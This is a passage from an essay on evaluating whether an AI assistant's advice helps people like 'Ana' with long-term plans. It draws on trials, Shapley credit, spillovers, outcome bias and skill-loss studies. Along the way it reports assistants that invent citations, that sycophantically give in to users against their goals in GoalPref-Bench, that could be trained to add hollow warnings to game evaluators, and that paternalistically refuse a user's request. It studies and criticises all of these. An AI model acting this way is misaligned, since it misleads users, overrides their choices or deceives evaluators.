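A lottery for access also doesn't control how each conversation goes, which depends partly on chance and the participant's character. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist steers the conversation towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation gets worse. Similarly, if clerks who had long, detailed conversations with the assistant do better than clerks who asked one vague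 question, the first group may just be better at planning. The lottery therefore supports claims about the effect of access, but not about the effect of long conversations.

A company can better isolate the effect of what the assistant says by randomising the assistant's instructions. For example, whenever a user asks about a course, the company could randomly choose whether to tell the assistant to mention licensing. This would estimate the effect of the instruction, which may differ from the effect of the licensing warning if the assistant sometimes ignores the instruction.

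A college that can't stop its students from using a public assistant can randomly encourage some of them to use it. It might send half of them, chosen at random, an invitation with a short guide. Suppose 60% of the invited students use the assistant and 48% qualify, while 40% of the others use it and 45% qualify. As with Levitt's coin toss, dividing the difference in qualifying by the difference in use gives the average effect on the 20% who used the assistant only because they were invited. Their chance of qualifying rose by 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 percentage points, provided that the invitation didn't put anyone off using the assistant. A guide that also listed application deadlines would make this calculation invalid, because students could benefit from the guide without using the assistant. The result also wouldn't apply to Ana if she would have used the assistant anyway.

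Companies can run hold-out groups more easily, since they already control who gets a new feature. Facebook's experiment with removing quality filters worked this way. If an assistant gained a memory of users' long-term plans, the company could withhold the memory from one user in twenty and compare the two groups' progress. But both groups would still have the assistant, so the company would learn what the memory added, not whether the assistant was worth having. Some people in the hold-out group might also switch to a rival product that has a memory.

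Staggered release is often easier to accept, because everyone gets the help eventually. If a college system gives its campuses an assistant in random order over two years, researchers can compare campuses that have it with those still waiting. Once the last campus has it, researchers can only compare longer use with shorter use. A difference five years later in how many students qualify would show the effect of a head start, which could be small even if the assistant had a large effect.

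*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a stepped design for people who use an algorithm repeatedly, which separates the immediate effect of help from the effects of getting used to it and of changes in a person's own skill. But according to the paper, language models break the design's assumptions, since their answers depend on what users type and they can adapt to a user over time. If Ana and the assistant are changing in response to each other, it is hard to say which change produced her progress.

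All of these designs become harder to run as the time horizon gets longer. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that long participation schedules lead people to drop out, and that people behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Checking nursing registers later would avoid some of the dropout but could not show what had happened along the way.

### Dividing credit between two helpers

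Suppose a well-run trial has solved these problems. It offered some clerks an assistant, some a mentor, some both and some neither, and then recorded how many became nurses:

| Help | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Assistant only | 0.20 |
| Mentor only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Together, the two helpers raise the probability by 0.60. Removing the assistant lowers it by 0.40, and removing the mentor lowers it by 0.50. These losses add up to 0.90, more than the whole gain. Alone, the assistant adds 0.10 and the mentor adds 0.20, which accounts for only half of the gain. The other half depends on having both helpers, perhaps because the mentor corrects the assistant's mistakes and the assistant answers questions at midnight, so it can't be credited to either of them separately.

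The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. We imagine the helpers joining one at a time, credit each with what it adds when it joins, and average over every possible order:

assistant's share = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25

mentor's share = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.60. Shapley proved that his is the only rule that always divides the whole gain, gives equal shares to helpers with identical contributions, gives nothing to a helper who never adds anything, and, when two separate gains are combined, gives each helper the sum of their shares of each. In cases of overdetermination, where removing either helper alone changes nothing, the rule splits the credit between them.

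A college that has both helpers and drops the assistant will lower the probability by 0.40, while one that has neither and buys the assistant will raise it by 0.10. The assistant's Shapley share of 0.25 is the average of these two effects, and no comparison in the table gives that number. Shapley shares could be a fair way to divide a bonus, but a college deciding which helper to keep should use the four probabilities directly.

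The shares also depend on whom we include. So far, Ana's own work has been part of the background. If we count her as a third contributor and assume that nobody becomes a nurse without working for it, there are six possible orders and a total of 0.70 to divide. Ana gets 0.35, the mentor gets 0.20, and the assistant gets 0.15, down from 0.25 even though nothing about the assistant has changed. The assistant's share would probably change again if we added Ana's teachers and her sister.

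Averaging over every order ignores the order in which things happened. Suppose the assistant persuaded Ana to look for a mentor, and she would never have found one otherwise. Without the assistant she would have had neither helper, so it raised her chance by the full 0.60. The mentor was still necessary for most of that gain. An evaluator therefore has to find out how the helpers came into Ana's life before deciding whether to treat them as separate contributors.

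The shares describe groups of people, so they don't mean that the assistant caused 25% of Ana's success, and they don't narrow the range of possible answers about whether she in particular needed it. They are also hard to estimate, because each combination of helpers present or absent requires its own group, which means four groups for two helpers and 1,024 for ten.

### Credit over a sequence of advice

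The same problem arises with a single helper. Ana may have asked the assistant hundreds of questions over several years, and it is hard to tell which answers mattered. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. It is central to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them.

A chess program may make 40 moves before it gets a result. In one simple method, a win makes the program a little more likely to repeat each of its moves the next time it reaches the same position, and a loss makes it a little less likely. A blunder in a game the program goes on to win therefore gets the same credit as a brilliant move. But over millions of games, the program wins less often after the blunder than after the alternatives, and the errors average out. The method depends on having many complete games, which are called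 episodes.

Better methods need fewer episodes. One is to estimate the chance of success at each stage and give each step credit for the change. For Ana, the estimates might be:

| Stage | Estimated chance of becoming a nurse | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before she asks the assistant | 30% | |
| After the conversation | 40% | +10 |
| After she gets a college place | 60% | +20 |
| After her first-year exams | 80% | +20 |
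| Registered as a nurse | 100% | +20 |

The changes add up to 70 points, so each part of the rise is assigned to a stage. But the estimates have to come from many other people's lives, since Ana has gone through each stage only once. The assistant also did not necessarily cause the 10-point rise. If Ana mentions in the conversation that she has already passed a biology exam, the estimate should rise even if the assistant's answer is useless. If her sister offers to lend her money on the same day, the rise will include the effect of that offer too.

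Evaluators can't rerun Ana's life from age 30 with different advice, the way a chess program can return to a position and try another move. They can compare groups of people instead, but the groups must be large. Suppose one piece of advice raises the share of clerks who become nurses from 45% to 50%. With 800 clerks who get the advice and 800 who don't, the expected difference is only about twice the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty due to chance. The evaluators would have to wait years for the result, then repeat the study for the next piece of advice.

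### When one person's gain is another's loss

So far we have assumed that helping one person doesn't affect anyone else's result. In potential-outcomes notation, Ana's Y(0) is assumed to be the same whether or not her colleagues have an assistant. If help also affects people who didn't get it (a spillover), even a perfect lottery can give a misleading result.

Suppose 100 equally able clerks apply for 50 nursing places, and a lottery gives half of them an assistant to help with their applications. Thirty of the helped clerks get in, and so do 20 of the others. The success rates are 60% and 40%, an apparent effect of 20 percentage points. But the college has only 50 places, so if all 100 clerks had the assistant, 50 would get in, the same number as if none did.

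Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for displacement in France. The government paid private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each job seeker every week, look for suitable vacancies and stay in touch for the first six months of a new job. The agencies got most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it.

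The researchers used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local areas who would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second determined which individuals in each area would get the offer. The researchers could then compare people without an offer in areas where some of their competitors had one with people in areas where nobody did.

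Among people who were not working at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those without one in the same areas. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the benefit. But people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. An offer therefore raised a person's chance by only about 0.4 points compared with areas with no programme, and most of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group doing worse.

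J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that even the advantage over neighbours had disappeared after twelve months. In the most competitive job markets, people in programme areas who weren't offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than people in areas with no programme. J-PAL also points out that only 35% of those offered help enrolled, and that the rest could lose jobs to those who did. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the effect on those who enrolled by dividing the 0.4 points by 35%, as they could in an encouragement design.

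The evidence for displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Displacement should also have made the loss grow as the share of people with offers rose, but it did not clearly do so. Crépon and colleagues think they may have had too few people to detect such a pattern. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so even a large change in the share of graduates with offers had little effect on total competition. Some of the losses may also have fallen on less educated job seekers, whom the study did not survey.

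Gautier, Muller and colleagues found in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* that unemployed people who were not in a Danish job search programme took longer to find work after it began in their region. Their economic model implied that extending the programme widely would do more harm than good, even though a standard cost-benefit analysis would have recommended it.

An online service can have the same problem. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave job seekers a web page with vacancies and suggested occupations, and varied the share who received it by region. Where fewer than half of job seekers had the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5%. But the researchers warn that giving personalised help to more people may change how well it works, because it changes which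 jobs people compete for. Telling one clerk about an overlooked nursing course may help her greatly, but if an assistant tells 10,000 clerks, the main effect may be more people waiting for the same places.

Spillovers can also make help look less useful than it is. If Ana tells a colleague in the comparison group about a bursary the assistant found, the colleague does better and the measured effect shrinks. Ana's gain also may not take a place from anyone else, because a college with more good applicants may open another class, particularly if it has several years to do so.

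Whether to subtract other people's losses depends on the question. If Ana wants to know whether the assistant advanced her plan, a place she won from another applicant counts in full. A health ministry that paid for the assistant in order to increase the number of nurses would count the same place as no gain. To answer the ministry's question, researchers would need to vary the share of people with the assistant across areas, as Crépon and colleagues did, and count everyone competing for the places.

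## Should help be judged by how it was given instead of how things turned out?

Even well-designed trials take years and leave a wide range of possible answers about Ana herself. An evaluator who can't wait can instead judge the assistant's advice by an ex ante standard, under which help was good if it was the best available given what the helper could have known at the time. A judgment that depends on how things turned out is ex post.

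In the earlier example, enrolling on a nursing course is worth 2 units on average to Ana, who has a 60% chance of finishing, so telling her to enrol is good advice even if she later drops out. Enrolling is worth −4 units on average to her colleague Marco, who has a 30% chance, so urging him to enrol is bad advice even if he gets lucky and qualifies. An evaluator who judged only by results would mark down 40% of the good advice given to people like Ana and approve 30% of the bad advice given to people like Marco.

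The standard covers what the helper could have known, not just what it did know. An assistant that never checked whether a course leads to a nursing licence has no excuse, because anyone can look that up. But nobody could fairly blame it for not foreseeing that the government would abolish a bursary two years later.

An evaluator can apply this standard on the day of the conversation, without working out what Ana in particular would have done otherwise. But the standard only measures whether the assistant advised her well, not whether the advice advanced her plan.

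### Why results distort the judgment

People find it hard to ignore results even when they mean to. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

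The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so that no one could know more than the stated odds. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even rated his decision to take the $200 more highly if they learned that the gamble would have failed.

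In the first experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger effect, probably because each person saw only one version and so could not try to rate the versions consistently. The effect appeared even among those who said outcomes should not count. Evaluators should therefore read Ana's conversation with the assistant before they learn whether she became a nurse, because telling them to disregard the result is not enough.

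Results can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about the decision from its outcome. If a careers adviser keeps no notes and all ten clerks he sends on a course fail, he probably missed something. Results also improve later estimates. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 clerks that they each have a 60% chance of finishing, and only 300 finish. Any one clerk may have been unlucky, but the estimate was almost certainly too high. If the assistant still gives that estimate the following year, its advice is bad by the ex ante standard, because its developers could have known better by then.

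### How courts judge trustees

The law already applies a version of this standard to people who manage money for others. A New Hampshire statute, *Reviewing Compliance*, requires courts to judge a trustee's investment decisions by the trustee's conduct rather than the return, and by the circumstances at the time, "not by hindsight".

For example, employees of Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, sued over two investment options in their retirement plan that had performed poorly. Writing for a US federal appeals court in *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation*, Judge Bibas (2026) ruled for the company. He considered whether the committee in charge had examined its adviser's data and sought more where necessary, understood the reasons for the advice, and otherwise followed a reasonable process. The committee had met every quarter, questioned the fund managers, commissioned comparisons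 with other funds, and put one of the two options on a watch list.

The employees had pointed to a few weak years, but Bibas wrote that "short-term underperformance does not prove long-term imprudence". He quoted an earlier ruling that five years of results are not enough to condemn a fund meant to grow for fifty. An evaluator who judged the help Ana received by her bank balance in her second year of training would make the same mistake as the employees.

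If the committee had been careless, the court would then have asked whether a prudent investor would have made the same decision. Similarly, an assistant that guesses a course leads to a licence, and happens to be right, has been careless but has done no harm.

The legal standard is less demanding than the ex ante standard, since trustees do not have to choose the best investment. That makes it better suited to assigning blame, because an evaluator can seldom show which of several sensible answers was best. A company choosing between two assistants should still prefer the one that gives better advice, even if both are prudent.

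Courts also have an easier task in one respect. A retirement fund exists to provide money, whereas an evaluator of Ana's assistant first has to find out what she wanted.

### Five things to check

For advice about a life plan, an evaluator could turn the ex ante standard into five criteria:

| Criterion | What to check in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| The information was true | Does the course lead to a nursing licence, as the assistant told her? |
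| The helper raised likely failures | Did it mention night shifts, lost pay and how many students drop out? |
| The helper kept options open | Did it suggest that she get a place before resigning? |
| The help followed the person's own aims | Did it allow for the time she wants with her mother? |
| The person's abilities are intact | Can she write and calculate as well as before when the assistant is unavailable? |

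The evaluator can check the first four against the conversation and public records. The fifth requires a test of Ana herself.

There is some evidence that assistants fall short on the first two. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) observed and interviewed 14 people as they used ChatGPT to plan for goals such as losing weight, preparing to make films and learning about microfinance. People liked having a large goal divided into steps, but many found the plans generic or idealised, and some caught mistakes. One said that ChatGPT invented citations, and another that it had planned a daytime schedule for a day when he would arrive at night. Participants wanted it to be more open about uncertainty and possible failure.

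An idealised plan can mislead even if every step in it is reasonable. If Ana's plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An assistant that truthfully tells her each step is likely to go well may still leave her far too confident in the whole plan.

Wang and Liu studied a small group. They switched off ChatGPT's memory and often supplied the wording of the requests, which may have made some of the plans more generic than usual. They did not follow up with participants to see whether the plans worked. One participant said that very detailed plans made her anxious, so an assistant that listed every possible failure might do harm. It would do better to raise the few that are both likely and serious.

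Researchers can more easily test on a large scale whether assistants keep to a person's own aims. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) built GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios. In each, someone has a long-term goal and a conflicting immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but preferring extreme workouts. For ten rounds, one copy of the language model Qwen3 235B gave advice while another played the user and objected to anything that required effort. A third model judged whether each answer still served the goal.

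Each round raised the odds that the adviser would side with the user's preference by about 40%. A description of the user's personality made no clear difference, but the adviser gave in significantly more often when the user argued from detailed personal experience. If Ana says she is exhausted and asks whether she can skip the biology module, an assistant may agree more readily the more she tells it about her week.

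Personal details can also make advice more independent. In a separate test by Kelley and Riedl on 250 personal questions, eight of nine models were more likely to challenge how a user framed a problem when they had a description of that user.

These tests used simulated users, and only one model went through the ten rounds. The scenarios also specify in advance which wish is the person's real goal, but real people sometimes object because they have learned something. If Ana says after a week of night shifts that she can't go on, an assistant that keeps defending her original goal may be failing her.

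There is less evidence on keeping options open. Rawls's principle of postponement gives a reason to do so, but an evaluator would need trials to know whether people who get a place before they resign do better in the long run or just hesitate longer.

### What people can do when the help stops

The fifth criterion has the best evidence behind it, though nearly all of it covers short periods. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with AI from what they can do without it. Let K₀ be someone's unaided ability before a period of use and K₁ their unaided ability afterwards. The effect of the help on ability is then

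average of (K₁ − K₀) with help − average of (K₁ − K₀) without help

Companies can see the essays and code that people produce with an assistant, but they can measure K₁ only by testing people without the assistant.

Two recent studies tested how people performed without AI after some of them had used it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some could use GPT-5 for a set of practice problems, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more problems alone.

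| Test without AI | Average score after AI help | Average score with no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Programming quiz | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The quiz averages come from InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

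The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. In the second, a test before the practice removed this problem, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

The researchers also counted how often people skipped problems. After AI help, people skipped more problems in the first fractions experiment (20% versus 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% versus 1%). In the second fractions experiment, the difference was too small to rule out chance. For Ana, a habit of giving up could be worse than a gap in knowledge, because her plan requires three years of difficult work.

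How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers later scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use among their programmers. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three patterns where people left most of the thinking to the assistant, and from 65% to 86% in the three where they asked for explanations or worked to understand the code. But people chose how to use the AI, so some of the difference may be because more motivated people asked better questions.

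A trial that Fan reviews assigned the type of help at random. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hint version raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

Help can also increase ability. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

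Most of these tests took place within minutes or days of the help. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the loss would last even a few hours. The longest follow-up among the trials Fan reviews is 45 days. In that trial, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied in the usual way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of data from a commercial mathematics platform and also links AI use to less learning, but it did not use random assignment.

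An evaluator should test the abilities the plan requires. A nurse has to calculate doses correctly, so if Ana can no longer handle fractions by herself, the assistant has damaged her plan even if it helped her complete every assignment. If she has become worse at writing application letters, that may hardly matter once she has a job.

### Could we measure all-purpose means instead?

These checks still require the evaluator to know Ana's plan. Another approach is to measure things useful for almost any plan and count help as good if it leaves people with more of them.

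Rawls calls such things primary goods. The social ones include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He first argued that every rational person would want them whatever else they wanted, and later that citizens need them as free and equal members of society. He used them to compare people's shares in a just society, not to judge advice. They still appeal to an evaluator because people with different plans can agree on their value. A nurse and a novelist, for example, can agree that more money and free time would help, even though they would use them differently.

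The economist Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get around a city. He proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. On this view, a place on an evening course adds nothing to Ana's capabilities if nobody else can look after her mother in the evenings.

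Computer scientists have a more mathematical version. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future. When every action has a certain result, it is

empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can reach by a given time)

When results depend partly on chance, an agent's empowerment is the most information its actions can carry about where it ends up, so situations reached mainly by luck count for less. An assistant could try to increase a user's empowerment without knowing what the user wants.

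Suppose Ana, as an office clerk with savings, can put herself in any of 8 situations within a year. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Midway through her training, with no salary and little money, she can reach only 4 situations (2 bits). As a registered nurse, she can reach 16 (4 bits). An evaluator who measured her empowerment during the training would conclude that the advice had harmed her.

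Waiting until she qualifies solves that problem, but her empowerment can also fall when her plan succeeds. Suppose Ana then takes a permanent post at the only hospital near her mother, buys a house there and has a child. She has everything she planned for, but her empowerment may fall to 1 bit. An assistant that tried to maximise it would have advised her against all three, and might have kept her collecting qualifications she never used. As Bratman pointed out, plans are useful partly because they rule options out.

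The measure also counts every situation equally. Ten office jobs that Ana would hate add more to it than the one nursing job she wants. An evaluator could count only the options she cares about, but that means asking about her plan again. Primary goods and capabilities have a milder form of the same problem, since someone has to decide how to weigh income against free time, and the novelist and the nurse will disagree.

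I think these measures are most useful for detecting unnecessary losses. If Ana resigns before she has a college place, she gives up her salary without getting any closer to becoming a nurse, whereas her plan requires her to give it up when the course begins. An evaluator can object to the early resignation without thinking that people should always keep their options open.

### Are the criteria only more proxies?

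The main objection to process criteria is that nobody has shown that advice meeting them leads to better lives. Like ratings, they are early measures, and they could fail in the same ways as other surrogates. Warnings might discourage people from changes they would have been glad to make, as many of Levitt's coin-tossers were glad to have made theirs. A developer could also train an assistant to add three standard warnings to every answer, which would satisfy a careless evaluator without helping anyone.

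The Cambridge-Somerville counsellors are the hardest case for a defender of the criteria. They acted on the best ideas of their time, and a panel of experts in 1940 would probably have approved of their work. Yet it seems to have done no good on average and may have done harm. The counsellors did nothing wrong by the ex ante standard, but anyone who started the same programme today would have to take McCord's findings into account. The ex ante standard therefore still depends on long-run results, because those results change what later helpers can know.

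A defender can reply that some of the criteria don't need such evidence. If the assistant lies to Ana about night shifts and she turns out to love nursing, it has still wronged her, because she had a right to decide based on the facts. It would also wrong her by steering her towards aims that aren't her own. I find this reply convincing for giving true information and following the person's own aims. It is much weaker for pointing out likely failures, keeping options open and protecting abilities, which are valuable mainly for what they lead to.

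Researchers can test those three criteria. A company could randomly choose which users' assistants point out the most likely ways a plan could fail, then check years later how far both groups got with the plans they had described at the start. Until someone does this, evaluators who use these criteria are relying on plausible arguments and, for abilities, on experiments that mostly lasted less than an hour.

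### Who decides what is good for Ana?

The other serious objection is that the criteria are paternalistic. Suppose Ana has worked all day, an essay is due at midnight, and she asks the assistant to write it. An assistant that refuses in order to protect her writing skills puts its own view of her interests above hers. Liu and colleagues argue that good mentors know when not to help and that AI systems should too. But a student usually chooses a mentor knowing that the mentor will sometimes decline to help, and Ana may not have agreed to that.

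*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, but accepts that such systems could push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals for them. It adds that some people may prefer an assistant that simply follows instructions, and should be able to have one.

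So if Ana told the assistant in September to make her write her own first drafts, it can remind her of this at ten o'clock at night. If she never asked for that, it can tell her she may learn less and then do as she asks, if the college allows it. Telling her about a risk leaves the decision with her, so the first two criteria are hardly paternalistic.

Ana's consent in September doesn't settle what an assistant should do at ten o'clock, when she wants something different. An assistant that always obeyed the earlier instruction would be treating her like Parfit's Russian nobleman. She should be able to cancel the instruction, but if she can do so in a second whenever she is tired, it will protect her from very little. One compromise is for her to decide in advance when she will reconsider.

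### Reviewing the plan at set times

Trustees have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, which is why it mattered that Quest's committee met every quarter. Ana could do something similar. At the start, she writes down her plan in her own words, the abilities she wants to keep, and what would make her think again. Every six months she compares what has happened with what she wrote. She might ask:

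- Did anything the assistant told me turn out to be false?
- Did I run into a problem that it could have warned me about?
- What can I still do without it?
- Do I still want what I wrote down, and if not, what changed my mind?

This partly answers both objections. Ana applies her own standard, so nobody imposes one on her, and each review adds evidence about whether the early advice was sound. The reviews also help her notice whether the assistant has reshaped her aims.

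Her answers will still have faults. Outcome bias will probably make the assistant's advice look worse to her than it was if she has just failed an exam, and better if she has just passed. Someone who doesn't know her results could read the old conversations and judge the advice separately. A good review is a reason to keep using the assistant, but it doesn't prove that the assistant affected her results.
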